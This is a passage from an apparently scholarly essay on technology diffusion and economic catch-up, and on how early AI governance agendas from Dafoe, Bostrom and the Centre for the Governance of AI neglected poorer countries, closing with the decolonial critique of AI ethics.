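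Alice Amsden, an American political economist, argued in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) that all the late industrialisers of the twentieth century had to industrialise by learning to use borrowed technology, whereas Britain had done so by inventing, and Germany and the United States by innovating. In South Korea, the decisive work took place on the shop floor, where engineers got borrowed processes to run properly. The state supported much of this with cheap loans and protection, but it demanded exports in return and withdrew support from companies that failed to meet its demands. In Amsden's view, many other governments gave similar subsidies without requiring anything in return.

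In *Technological Capabilities and Industrialization* (1992), Sanjaya Lall distinguished three abilities: choosing and installing equipment, running and improving it, and exchanging knowledge with suppliers and customers. A textile mill might run its looms competently but be unable to adjust them for local cotton, let alone design better ones. Lall stressed that much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. A licence or blueprint therefore conveys only part of it, and firms face a costly period of learning, with no guarantee of success, after they install a machine.

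Other economists doubted how much learning had happened. Alwyn Young calculated in 1995 that most of East Asia's growth came from more investment, more schooling and more people in work. In South Korea, he found, efficiency had improved by less than 2 per cent a year while output grew by about 10 per cent. Richard Nelson and Howard Pack replied that the investment would not have raised output as it did unless firms had learned to use unfamiliar machines, so the effects of investment and learning could not be neatly separated. Their reply is persuasive because many countries have bought machinery on a large scale and got little growth from it, but it doesn't settle whether governments chose the right industries. The World Bank's *The East Asian Miracle* (1993) gave more credit to stable economic policy and basic education.

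Keun Lee, a South Korean economist, examined which fields a latecomer can enter. In *Schumpeterian Analysis of Economic Catch-up* (2013), he used patent citations to measure how quickly knowledge goes out of date. In fast-moving fields, patents mostly cite and build on recent ones. From the mid-1980s, South Korean and Taiwanese companies moved into these fields, especially electronics, while inventors in Latin America's larger economies stayed in slower ones. Lee reasoned that a newcomer to a fast-moving field has less old knowledge to master, and that the incumbents' experience soon loses its value. But these companies already had capable engineers. In a country without such engineers, a technology in a fast-moving field may be obsolete by the time anyone has learned to use it.

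### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

Case studies of successful companies cannot show how common their experience was. Gregory Clark's 1987 study of cotton mills moved towards a wider comparison. Mills around the world used much the same machinery in 1910, yet one worker in New England did as much work as nearly six in India, China, Japan or Greece. The presence of a machine was therefore a poor guide to how much people produced with it. Clark attributed the difference to local culture, but this fits badly with how quickly Japanese mills later became some of the most competitive in the world.

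In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries to estimate that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They also found that newer technologies spread faster, and they attributed at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries to differences in adoption.

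Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured how intensively countries use a technology as well as how late they adopt it. They studied 25 technologies, from the mechanised spindle of 1779 to the internet, in 139 countries. For each technology in each country, they traced a quantity such as tonnes of steel or number of telephones over time, relative to the size of the economy. The curves rise steeply, then flatten, and have nearly the same shape everywhere. A curve that starts later shows a longer adoption lag, and one that settles at a lower level shows less intensive use, because fewer firms use the technology or each uses less of it.

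Historical records often begin after a technology arrives, so the economists inferred the arrival date from the bend in the curve. Growth slows as a technology ages, so a curve that is still bending sharply indicates recent adoption. The method failed for about a third of the pairs, usually because the data began too late to show the bend. That left 1,189 usable estimates.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag in years | Average intensity of use (Western countries = 100) |
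|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Adoption lags shrank, most quickly in poorer countries. Non-Western countries adopted a technology invented in 1820 about 42 years later than Western countries (which here include Japan). For a technology invented in 1983, the fitted trends imply a gap of about three years. But non-Western countries' intensity of use relative to the West fell by about half a per cent with each later year of invention.

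Across all 25 technologies, average intensity of use was 47 per cent of the Western level. Comin and Mestieri's introduction gives this as the figure for non-Western countries, but the average in their table includes Western countries, so the real gap must be wider. Intensity tends to be lower for newer technologies, but the trend is rough. The year of invention explains only 11 per cent of the variation among non-Western countries, and relative intensity was higher for computers than for cars.

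To estimate the effect on incomes, they put the trends in lags and intensity into a model of economic growth. Average income in the West was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. The simulated gap widened about three-quarters as much as the real one. When they held the gap in intensity at its pre-industrial level and let only the lags change, the simulated ratio of Western to non-Western income was almost the same in 2000 as in 1820.

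The simulation cannot show that low use made countries poor, because poverty also reduces use. The method adjusts for national income, but the adjustment relies on assumptions about how demand for technology grows as people become richer. Under different assumptions, intensity of use still diverged, but slightly more slowly. A larger limitation is that intensity of use is a residual, so it may reflect missing roads, scarce credit or a powerful industry that blocks a rival. Comin and Mestieri measured the size of the problem that Amsden and Lall had tried to explain, but did not try to determine which of these causes was responsible.

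*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, seems to contradict this finding. It reported that countries converged in their use of a typical technology by about 4 per cent a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. Both findings can be true, because the gap narrows as late adopters start using a technology but may stop narrowing well before they reach the leaders' level, and may stop sooner for newer technologies than for older ones.

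More recent data offer some hope that the divergence has ended. In 2026 Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, repeated the exercise for the World Intellectual Property Organization with 31 technologies, including three generations of mobile network. For technologies invented after 1990, poorer countries were catching up in intensity, and for 4G they exceeded the rich countries' level by 35 per cent. But the mobile networks are the only technologies in that group, and the economists measured them by the number of people living within range of a signal. That is closer to measuring whether a technology has arrived than how much people use it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026) reports that 97 per cent of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G network, but only 76 per cent use the internet.

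### Two countries that get everything in the same year

Researchers can use Comin and Mestieri's model to calculate how much output a country loses by using technologies less. Suppose two countries receive every new technology in the same year. Country A uses each one at the Western level and produces 100 units per worker. Country B uses each at 47 per cent of that level, perhaps because fewer of its firms have credit, reliable electricity or trained staff.

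With as many machines and materials as country A, country B would produce 47 to country A's 100. But country B must make these inputs or buy them with what it produces, and they have a weight of 30 per cent in the model. An economy that produces 47 can afford only 47 per cent as many of them, which lowers its output to about 37. It can then afford fewer still, so output falls to 35 and finally settles at 34. The income ratio is (1/0.47) raised to the power 1/0.7, or about 2.9, so country A is nearly three times as rich even though no technology reached country B late.

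Now suppose that country B uses every technology as fully as A but receives it 42 years later. If technical progress raises incomes by 2 per cent a year, A is 2.3 times as rich as B. Cutting the delay to six years reduces A's lead to 13 per cent. A policy that speeds up arrival can therefore close nearly all of this gap, but it does nothing about the first gap, which comes from underuse. The calculation of that first gap assumes that B underuses every technology. Underusing only one would reduce B's income far less, unless most industries depended on it.

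### Access, skills and outcomes

Researchers on the digital divide reached a similar conclusion by studying people instead of economies. The phrase "digital divide" became popular in the 1990s, when the United States government began to count which households had telephones, computers and internet connections. Inequality in access is the easiest kind to measure and is still large between countries.

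The table compares the latest ITU estimates for the two ends of the income scale. Its last row comes from the agency's ICT Development Index, which combines ten indicators of access, use and affordability. CADE's *ITU report says global connectivity is improving, but gaps remain* (2026) breaks the index down by income group.

| 2026 | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People using the internet | 93% | 32% |
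| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of a 5G network | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly data per mobile broadband subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |
| ICT Development Index, out of 100 | 93 | 42 |

The figure of 32 per cent is uncertain. The World Bank's *Atlas of Global Development 2026* put internet use in low-income countries at less than a quarter, alongside an older count of people offline. Some of the difference probably comes from revised estimates rather than new users. Price is one obstacle, as a basic mobile data plan costs 1.2 per cent of average income in the median country but 6.1 per cent in the least developed countries. The gaps are narrowing in places, and ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2026) reports the strongest recent gains among low- and lower-middle-income economies.

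Eszter Hargittai, a sociologist then at Princeton, drew attention to differences in online skills in *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2002). She asked 54 internet users from a New Jersey county to find things online, such as tax forms and political candidates' positions. All of them had access, but some quickly found what others took many minutes to find or never found. Older people did worse and more experienced users did better.

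Outcomes can differ even between people with similar access and habits. *The Third-Level Digital Divide* (2015), by Alexander van Deursen and Ellen Helsper, reports a Dutch survey of what people had gained from being online, such as a better job, a cheaper purchase or useful medical information. People of higher social status gained more, though they did not necessarily use the internet more. Both studies took place in rich countries with good connections. They show that inequalities in skills and outcomes can persist after access is nearly universal, but give little indication of how large those inequalities are in a country such as Malawi.

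One Laptop per Child tested what access to computers could do on its own. Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the project in 2005 to give a cheap, sturdy laptop to every child in poorer countries, on the theory that children would largely teach themselves. Peru bought hundreds of thousands of the laptops. Julian Cristia and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 318 rural primary schools there. In the schools that received laptops, the number of computers rose from about one for every eight pupils to more than one each. The children used them a great deal, but after 15 months they scored no better in mathematics and language than children in the other schools, though they showed some signs of improvement in general reasoning. Santiago Cueto and colleagues followed a larger group of Peruvian schools for ten years and found better computer skills but still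 no improvement in school results.

Peru's laptops arrived in schools where few teachers knew how to build lessons around them and hardly any classroom had an internet connection. A trial in Delhi had a different result. Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian offered children free places by lottery at after-school centres, where software adjusted exercises to each child's level and an assistant taught small groups. Within five months, the lottery winners were well ahead of the losers in mathematics and Hindi. The Peruvian programme had offered neither this kind of software nor the extra teaching, though the Delhi trial could not separate their effects.

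Access to technology can also bring large benefits when the other conditions for using it are in place. M-Pesa, a Kenyan service launched in 2007, lets people send money by text message from a basic mobile phone. Its success depended on tens of thousands of shopkeepers who took in cash and paid it out. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted about 2 per cent of Kenyan households out of poverty, partly by helping women move from farming into small businesses. Milford Bateman and colleagues disputed the estimate, arguing that it overlooked businesses that failed and customers who fell into debt, and that much of the profit went to foreign shareholders.

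### Included on bad terms

Bateman's last objection concerns people who are already connected, so closing a gap in access or skills would not answer it. Richard Heeks, who studies digital development at the University of Manchester, developed this point more generally in *Digital inequality beyond the digital divide* (2022). Research on the digital divide had treated exclusion as the problem and inclusion as the remedy. By the time he wrote, most people in the Global South had some connection to digital systems, and many of the inequalities he saw came from how these systems worked.

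Heeks used the term "adverse digital incorporation" for cases where people's inclusion in a digital system allows a more advantaged group to extract disproportionate value from their work or resources. For example, a driver might borrow money to buy a car and join a ride-hailing app. The driver has a smartphone, knows how to use it and earns an income from it, so a survey would record success at all three levels of the digital divide. If the company then cuts fares and raises its commission, the driver still has to repay the loan and may have nowhere else to find passengers. Bargaining power, competition between apps or a rule on commissions might help the driver, but better access or training would not.

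The argument resembles Cardoso and Faletto's on industrialisation through foreign companies. It also shares a weakness with some dependency writing, because "disproportionate" needs a standard of comparison. The driver may earn less than the company promised but more than in any previous job. Heeks built the concept from existing case studies and did not try to measure how often such harm outweighs the benefits. The concept does identify a harm that adoption figures don't show, since the driver and a well-paid programmer both count as users.

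### What a new general technology requires

Some technologies, such as steam power and electricity, are useful in most industries and prompt further inventions wherever they spread. Underusing these technologies causes the greatest losses, and their benefits come slowly even in rich countries. The economic historian Paul David described how this happened with electricity in the United States in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories in 1900 and did not supply half until about 1920. Factory owners had built tall factories around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. To benefit fully from electricity, they needed low buildings with a motor on each machine, and many waited until the old factory wore out.

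If American manufacturers took forty years to reorganise, even with plentiful capital and engineers, a poorer country will need help with more than buying equipment. The World Bank applied this lesson to digital technology in its *World Development Report 2016*. It found that phones and internet connections had spread much faster than the expected gains in growth, jobs and public services, and blamed missing "analog complements", meaning competition between businesses, workers' skills and accountable institutions. To improve skills, for example, a school system needs years to train its teachers, and a ministry that pays for this training has less to spend on textbooks.

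AI chatbots have arrived faster than any technology in Comin and Mestieri's data. Fink and colleagues note that the United States produced more than 70 per cent of the world's traffic to generative AI services at launch and about 25 per cent a month later. These figures count visits, and a visit may be a student trying a service once. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians with access to a model seldom followed its most serious warnings in full.

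Researchers who wrote about AI governance after 2014 could easily have found most of this work. Comin and Hobijn published in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, and the World Bank's report appeared two years before Dafoe's agenda. Unfamiliarity is therefore a weaker excuse for omitting research on catch-up than for omitting dependency theory, which had largely vanished from university courses.

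This research does not show that the spread of a powerful technology is safe. Comin and Mestieri measured average use across whole economies, but security officials worry about the most capable and ill-intentioned users. A country can have too few trained nurses to make good use of a medical model and still have a dozen people able to misuse one, since they would need skills, money and equipment only for themselves.

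## How the first AI governance agendas treated poorer countries, 2014 to 2021

Dafoe released the first full version of his agenda in August 2018, thirteen months after its first draft. Its 53 pages consist largely of questions about what AI will be able to do, how hard it will be to make safe, how governments, companies and publics will compete over it, and what institutions people might build if they managed to cooperate. The agenda has no section on poorer countries, which come up, mostly by implication, in a few remarks about economics.

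### A footnote to development theory

Dafoe wrote that AI was very likely to increase inequality between people and "probably also between countries". He referred readers to a later section on the world economy, where he explained why a few companies might capture most of the profits. A good AI service attracts customers, whose data improve the service. Building the service costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs very little, so latecomers struggle to compete. He added that countries without an AI industry worried that they were "being shut out of the most rewarding part of the global value chain", the series of steps from research to final sale.

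Prebisch had described a similar worry in 1950, and Dafoe knew that development economists' work was relevant to it. He refers to development theory in only one of the agenda's 118 footnotes, where he cites the political scientist Steven Weber's article *Data, Development, and Growth* (2017) for "high development theory" as applied to data. Paul Krugman coined that term for the work of economists such as Paul Rosenstein-Rodan and Albert Hirschman in the 1940s and 1950s. They argued that modern industries depend on one another for customers and supplies, so a factory that would be profitable in a rich country may fail in a poor one that lacks those other industries.

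Dafoe then turned to richer or more powerful countries. He mentioned American and European fears that China was using its market to extract technology from Western companies, and asked whether Canada could keep the returns on its investment in AI or would lose its talent to Silicon Valley. His examples of governments trying to claim a larger share of the profits were the European Union's rulings against Apple and Google and China's exclusion of Google and Facebook. Both methods require a market that companies cannot afford to lose, which Malawi does not have.

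Dafoe also asked what researchers might learn from electrification, computerisation and industrialisation. Economists had worked on that question for decades, but he cited neither Comin and Hobijn's research on technology adoption nor the World Bank's 2016 report.

He thought economic research mattered most while AI gave no military advantage. Once it did, he expected security to dominate economic considerations, or at least heavily shape them, although many insights about economic competition would also apply to military competition. He also thought his questions on jobs and domestic politics would be less relevant if AI with general reasoning ability arrived within ten years. To a student choosing a thesis, this ranking made the position of countries without AI companies look like a subject that might soon lose its importance.

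### Keeping technology from a rival

Dafoe's most direct suggestion that anyone should withhold technology comes in a section on how governments might close or control AI research. If a race to build advanced AI was likely, and a close race was more dangerous than one with a clear leader, he wrote, it would "arguably be preferable" for leaders to stop their capabilities "from diffusing to others".

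A model that Dafoe cited repeatedly, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how a narrow lead could be dangerous. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, also between 0 and 1.

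When two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by d, the follower can beat a leader who takes care s only by taking slightly less care than s − d. This gives the follower an expected payoff of almost s − d, while letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower accepts defeat as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − d, so s can be no more than d/e. With enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's care can be no more than 0.25, so the probability of disaster is 75 per cent. If the lead grows to 0.6, the probability falls to 25 per cent.

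This model represents teams with different skills and attitudes, not countries. The leader has a reason to keep technology from the runner-up but not from a team far behind, since that team would have to take even bigger risks to win. A hospital with a copy of a medical AI model is not close to competing in the race, whether it is in Malawi or Norway. Reducing enmity between teams is another remedy. At a lead of 0.2, halving enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the probability of disaster from 75 to 50 per cent. A believable promise to share the gains could therefore make a race safer without anyone withholding technology.

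Dafoe asked whether the danger of a small lead was "a robust conclusion" and cited a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart.

Elsewhere in the agenda he considered controls that would affect everyone. He wrote that preventing new extreme risks might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down readily. He asked which arrangements would infringe least, and acknowledged that several cooperating powers might manage without such concentrated authority. The strongest institution he described would hold a worldwide monopoly on militarily strategic AI.

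The idea of a monopoly came from nuclear history. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Dafoe recalled that many in his group had read up on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The agenda also mentions the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the International Atomic Energy Agency, but not the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which poorer countries obtained a promise of peaceful nuclear technology.

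A citation error shows how much of the nuclear bargain had been overlooked. Dafoe proposed an international agency to set safety standards for AI and credited the wording to Article II of the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute, but safety standards come under Article III. Article II sets out the agency's main objective, which is to spread the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity around the world.

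### Openness, misuse and a share for everyone

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers the sharing of source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques and goals, among other things. He concluded that the short-term effects of more openness were mostly good for society. He worried that just before the arrival of very advanced AI, shared code and science could let competitors catch up with one another, so that nobody could delay for safety without falling behind. Sharing safety techniques and goals seemed desirable in both periods. He also thought openness could make it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits. On balance, the paper supported the kind of openness that would let a health ministry download a medical model.

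Misuse is a reason for caution even when nobody is racing. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere expected AI to make many attacks cheaper. For example, writing a convincing fraudulent email takes time because the fraudster must first learn about the victim. If software does that research, more people can carry out attacks and more victims are worth targeting. They noted that software and research findings spread easily, and suggested that researchers explore assessing risks before publication and giving some users controlled access. Their argument depends on the cost of an attack, so it applies equally to fraudsters in rich and poor countries.

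The same small circle of researchers also wrote about sharing the benefits of AI. Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. With Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, he made "universal benefit" one of the goals of *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018). They argued that everyone alive when superintelligence arrives should receive a share of the gains, because everyone will have borne the risk. Dafoe's agenda lists universal benefit among eleven goals and cites the Asilomar principles, a statement of values from a 2017 conference, as broadly appealing. He added that governments might find it easier to commit to redistribution before anyone knew who would own the wealth.

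An equal claim on the proceeds of superintelligence could be worth far more to a Malawian nurse than any aid programme. But the principle of equal claims covers only how to divide the proceeds, not who will own, build and adapt the technology. Amsden and Lall had found that countries became richer by learning to produce things, an ability that transfers of money do not provide. The principle also takes effect only after a breakthrough that might be decades away, and gives no guidance on patents, prices or training before then.

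### Eighteen research ideas in 2021

In June 2021 Dafoe's group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, published a shorter guide for newcomers, *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021). It collected fourteen projects from people at the centre and four more on computing power. Anderljung and Carlier described the ideas as "longtermist", meaning that they gave great moral weight to the distant future. They made no strong claim that these were the most urgent topics, and each idea represented only its writer's view.

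None of the eighteen entries is about low-income countries. The subjects include American nuclear strategists in the early Cold War, nuclear safety in China, past fears about nanotechnology, the influence of Californian law, financial bubbles and mind-reading machines. Iran appears once, in an entry that discusses the Iranian airliner an American warship shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The entry uses the disaster to show that a weapons system can work perfectly and still mislead its operators.

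The economist Anton Korinek contributed the entry closest to development research. He proposed measuring how an AI product, such as a warehouse robot or a customer-service chatbot, affects workers and inequality. He also suggested studying how well the safety net of "a specific country" would protect people who lose their jobs. A researcher could have chosen Kenya or the Philippines, where call centres employ many people, but he did not suggest looking beyond one country's borders. A chatbot sold in Ohio may eliminate jobs in Manila, and no American safety net covers those workers. Korinek was aware of such effects, and in the same year he wrote about AI and developing countries with Martin Schindler and Joseph Stiglitz.

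"High-development theory" also appears in Markus Anderljung's entry on whether governments gain by backing national champions. He used Airbus as his example and cited an estimate that the commercial aircraft market was worth roughly $100 billion a year, or about 0.5 per cent of American or European output. He also asked how one country's AI champion affects other states' interests. His aim was to predict how strongly governments would pursue ambitious industrial policies, though the question would also suit a study of Brazil or Nigeria.

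Toby Shevlane's entry is about controlled access to models that stay on the developer's own computers. He asked what AI companies could learn from laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA. He proposed that developers prevent users from modifying or reverse-engineering a system without permission, which makes sense as protection against misuse. But Hyundai's engineers learned to build cars by modifying and taking apart other people's products, and Shevlane does not consider in the entry what users might lose if they can't do the same with AI.

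The word "proliferation" appears in Anderljung's entry on China's access to advanced chips, which summarises work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. Its researchers wanted the United States and its allies to limit which countries could make the most advanced chips, with a focus on China. They noted that most other countries could not make such chips either, and proposed keeping it that way, partly because an industry with few producers is easier to govern. Anderljung thought that the United States should use this power sparingly, and feared that it would not. Countries that bought all their advanced chips would have to keep doing so under this plan, but the entry does not discuss on what terms.

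The word "proliferate" alone is weak evidence of attitudes. The same list uses it for the possible spread of strict Californian laws and of guidelines that require banks to check their customers' identities. Mutimer's point about a metaphor taken from cancer does not fit these uses, because they describe the spread of rules that the writers considered potentially useful.

### What development researchers asked in 2018

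Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body that funds research in poorer countries, published its own agenda four months before Dafoe's. *Artificial intelligence and human development* (Smith and Neupane, 2018) made fifteen recommendations. Britain's aid ministry helped fund the work. Matthew Smith managed research programmes at the centre, and Sujaya Neupane was a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

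Smith and Neupane began with existing AI projects in the Global South. At Makerere University in Uganda, researchers had trained software to find malaria parasites in images of blood samples, and it did better than antibody tests, which often give false positives. South African researchers were working on machine translation because the country had eleven official languages. Smith and Neupane had little to report for most other places, and their first recommendation was to count AI projects, policies, data and skills across the Global South every one or two years.

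Their concerns overlapped with those of the Oxford group more than the titles suggest, but they asked different questions.

| Subject | Questions from Dafoe and his colleagues | Questions from Smith and Neupane |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Will automation destabilise governments or start a race to cut taxes? | What forms of income support, education and retraining would work in different countries? |
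| Openness | When should leading developers keep their research to themselves? | What would people with few skills and resources need in order to use and adapt open AI? |
| Regulation | What institutions could stop great powers from racing? | Which rules suit a country with little capacity to enforce them? |
| Computing power | How could suppliers monitor or restrict dangerous uses? | How can researchers in poorer countries get enough computing power and data? |

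Smith and Neupane wanted researchers in the Global South to lead and carry out the work, and warned governments there against adopting Northern regulations unchanged. They admitted in an endnote that their position in a Northern funding institution strongly influenced their outlook.

Smith and Neupane drew on some of the Oxford work, citing Bostrom's paper for the risks and benefits of openness and the malicious-use report for the falling cost of cyberattacks. They concluded from the report that people and governments without up-to-date security would be in growing danger, a point relevant to their readers. Dafoe's agenda, published four months after theirs, does not cite it, though he had little time to find it. Smith and Neupane dismissed the subject that mattered most to Dafoe. Their endnote quotes a 2016 expert panel that saw no cause for concern about AI as an imminent threat to humankind,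 and adds a joke about a video game in which computer-controlled characters built superweapons.

Their reference list includes the World Bank's 2016 report and research on the digital divide, but nothing by Prebisch, Amsden, Lall, Abramovitz or Comin. Even at an institution devoted to development, two people writing about AI in 2018 did not use dependency theory or the economics of catching up. This weakens any suggestion that the Oxford group was unusual in neglecting these ideas, although it does not make the neglect less harmful.

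### Omission, distrust and singling out

The charge of omission is largely correct. Dafoe's agenda and the 2021 list address countries that lack AI only in a parenthesis on inequality, a few sentences on the value chain, two mentions of high development theory and the goal of universal benefit. Each shows that the writers knew of the subject. Dafoe could have expanded the value-chain remark into a section on what such countries might do, but went on to discuss Canada, Europe and China.

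The evidence that these writers distrusted diffusion in general is mixed. Dafoe's advice to leaders depended on there being a race and on a narrow lead being dangerous, and Bostrom welcomed openness in the short term. The malicious-use report and the chip proposals favour tighter control more clearly. So does Dafoe's discussion of central authority over AI development, though he presented it as a possibility to study. None of these writers opposed the spread of AI applications in general. Dafoe expected great benefits for medicine, science and economic growth, and he worried about the most advanced capabilities. Rules aimed at those capabilities could still affect a hospital that uses a general model, and he did not ask how to prevent that.

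Neither Dafoe's agenda nor the 2021 list treats AI as more dangerous because it reaches a poor country. Dafoe's warnings about dictatorship concern democracies that might become dictatorships and the character of the American and Chinese governments. Neither text mentions Malawi or Norway, so swapping one country for the other would not change the analysis.

China is the exception, because the entry on chips singles it out. Anderljung noted a "more controversial" reason for doing so, the belief that American actions were more likely than Chinese ones to benefit the long-term future. A critic who counts China as part of the Global South can fairly cite this. But the same argument would apply to Russia and not to a poor country without an AI industry, so the passage is evidence of rivalry between great powers and provides little evidence about attitudes to poverty.

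Even Smith and Neupane's development agenda singled out poorer countries. They wrote that low- and middle-income settings magnify the risks of AI, because many governments there have little capacity to protect privacy and some are politically unstable. They mentioned authoritarian governments that had already used surveillance technology against dissidents, and they linked unemployment among young adults to the Arab Spring. These warnings would not fit a rich country such as Norway. But Smith and Neupane feared mainly for the people living in the countries they described, and they proposed building local skills and improving laws. Singling out a poor country is therefore not objectionable in itself, but it becomes so when the writer treats its people as a threat to others without good evidence, or proposes to deny them technology for their own protection without consulting them.

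### The choice of extreme risks

Dafoe defended his choice of topics in the agenda's preface. He wrote more about risks than opportunities because risks often require earlier preparation, markets are less likely to address them, and many people suffer more from a loss than they gain from an equal benefit. He focused on extreme risks because his intended readers already prioritized extreme stakes. He did not claim that these risks were likely, or even the most important, and he invited experts to write short reviews of topics he had neglected. He advised researchers to choose questions that were important, tractable and neglected, and that suited their skills and interests.

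This is a good defence against the complaint that he should have written about clinics and schools. When he gave his interview in 2018, his group had about a dozen people, and a group that size does more good by working on what others ignore. Thousands of people worked in aid agencies and development economics, while hardly anyone was working on how to avoid a reckless race for superintelligence.

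Some of Dafoe's criteria, however, could support work on poorer countries. Markets also neglect people with little money, which is why companies long invested so little in drugs for tropical diseases. AI in poorer countries was also a neglected subject, since Smith and Neupane found "precious little empirical research" to guide its use there. The advice to follow one's skills and interests made the choice of topics depend heavily on who joined. For the part of the agenda on politics, Dafoe asked for experts in domestic politics, international relations and national security. He urged the field to learn from political scientists about designing institutions instead of reinventing their work, but gave no such advice about development economists.

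In the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* in 2022, Dafoe still thought that attention to extreme risks helped the field invest enough in avoiding the worst outcomes. But he argued that work on different kinds of risk often overlapped, and that the field should welcome people with different motives and perspectives. Inequality, which was not among his four sources of catastrophic risk in 2018, now appeared in the first of four groups of risks. His explanation concerned workers' falling share of income and the threat to democracy, and again had little to do with inequality between countries.

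The defence is weakest on how to reach a worldwide agreement on AI, a question Dafoe put at the centre of his agenda. He wanted proposals that would "resonate globally", and said that researchers must understand the concerns of people from different backgrounds. He also wanted the proposals to suit the interests of powerful stakeholders, and the rest of the agenda gives those interests much more attention. The conditions he listed as making cooperation more likely included trust between the parties and ways to check compliance, but when he assessed trust in the case of AI, he considered only China and the West. A worldwide inspection system would also need the consent of governments such as Brazil's and Egypt's, which had long declined stricter nuclear inspections because they thought the nuclear powers had not kept their side of the bargain.

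## The decolonial critique of AI governance, 2019 to 2022

Ten months after Dafoe published his agenda, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counted who was writing the world's ethical guidelines for AI. The researchers, based in Zurich, started from four web pages that collect such documents and searched Google for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". They then followed references from one document to the next until they found nothing new. By 23 April 2019 they had 84 documents, nearly nine-tenths of them published after 2016.

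Twenty of the documents came from the United States and 14 from Britain. Of the 65 that came from a single country or from the European Union's institutions, 56 were from Europe or North America. Japan had four, and Australia, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India had one each. India was the only lower- or middle-income country on the list. African and South American countries appeared only through international organisations. Jobin and colleagues worried that the debate would neglect "local knowledge, cultural pluralism and global fairness".

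"The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" (2019) probably made the geographic imbalance look larger than it was, because it covered only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. That left out anything published only in Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Chinese. China is missing from the list, although its government had published a national AI plan in 2017 that called for ethical norms. Language may also explain the absence of South America. It explains much less about Africa, since the governments of Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana work in English and Senegal's works in French.

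Counting publishers also cannot show that other authors would have written something different. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 documents and fairness in 68, but solidarity, their heading for safety nets and sharing the gains from AI, in only six. The Indian document, a draft national strategy, is slight evidence of other priorities because it concentrates on health care, farming, education, cities and transport.

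At least three of the 84 documents came from people worried about extreme risks: the malicious-use report, OpenAI's charter and the Asilomar principles. The rest are mostly about AI ethics in general.

Eugenio Garcia, a Brazilian diplomat, asked about this imbalance in the title of a 2021 essay on the international governance of AI, "Where Is the Global South?" Countries may be absent because their ministries lack the staff to write guidelines, have more urgent work, or write guidelines that nobody abroad reads. The decolonial critics looked for an explanation in history.

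### Coloniality and its five sites

The best-known version of their argument came partly from inside the AI industry. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) proposed that AI developers should use the history of colonialism to foresee harm. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Png was at the Oxford Internet Institute, which, like FHI, was part of the University of Oxford.

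The critique's central term is coloniality, the patterns of power that began under colonial rule and outlast it. An independent country may still teach in the former ruler's language, sell the same crops to the same buyers and keep laws that the colonial government wrote. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who had written on dependency in the 1960s, traced this power to control over authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. Prebisch had been concerned with prices and wages, but Quijano also included knowledge, which allowed later writers to argue that people who decide what goes into a data set hold a kind of colonial power too.

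Mohamed and colleagues distinguish "metropoles", the centres of power, from "peripheries", which have less power and contest the centre's authority. They describe dependency theory as an extension of this model that ties colonial history to present-day underdevelopment, citing a chapter on the Solomon Islands. They do not discuss the dependency theorists Prebisch, Frank or Cardoso, or use the economics of catching up. The critics who did most to bring colonial history into AI ethics therefore took little from the development research that the early agendas had neglected.

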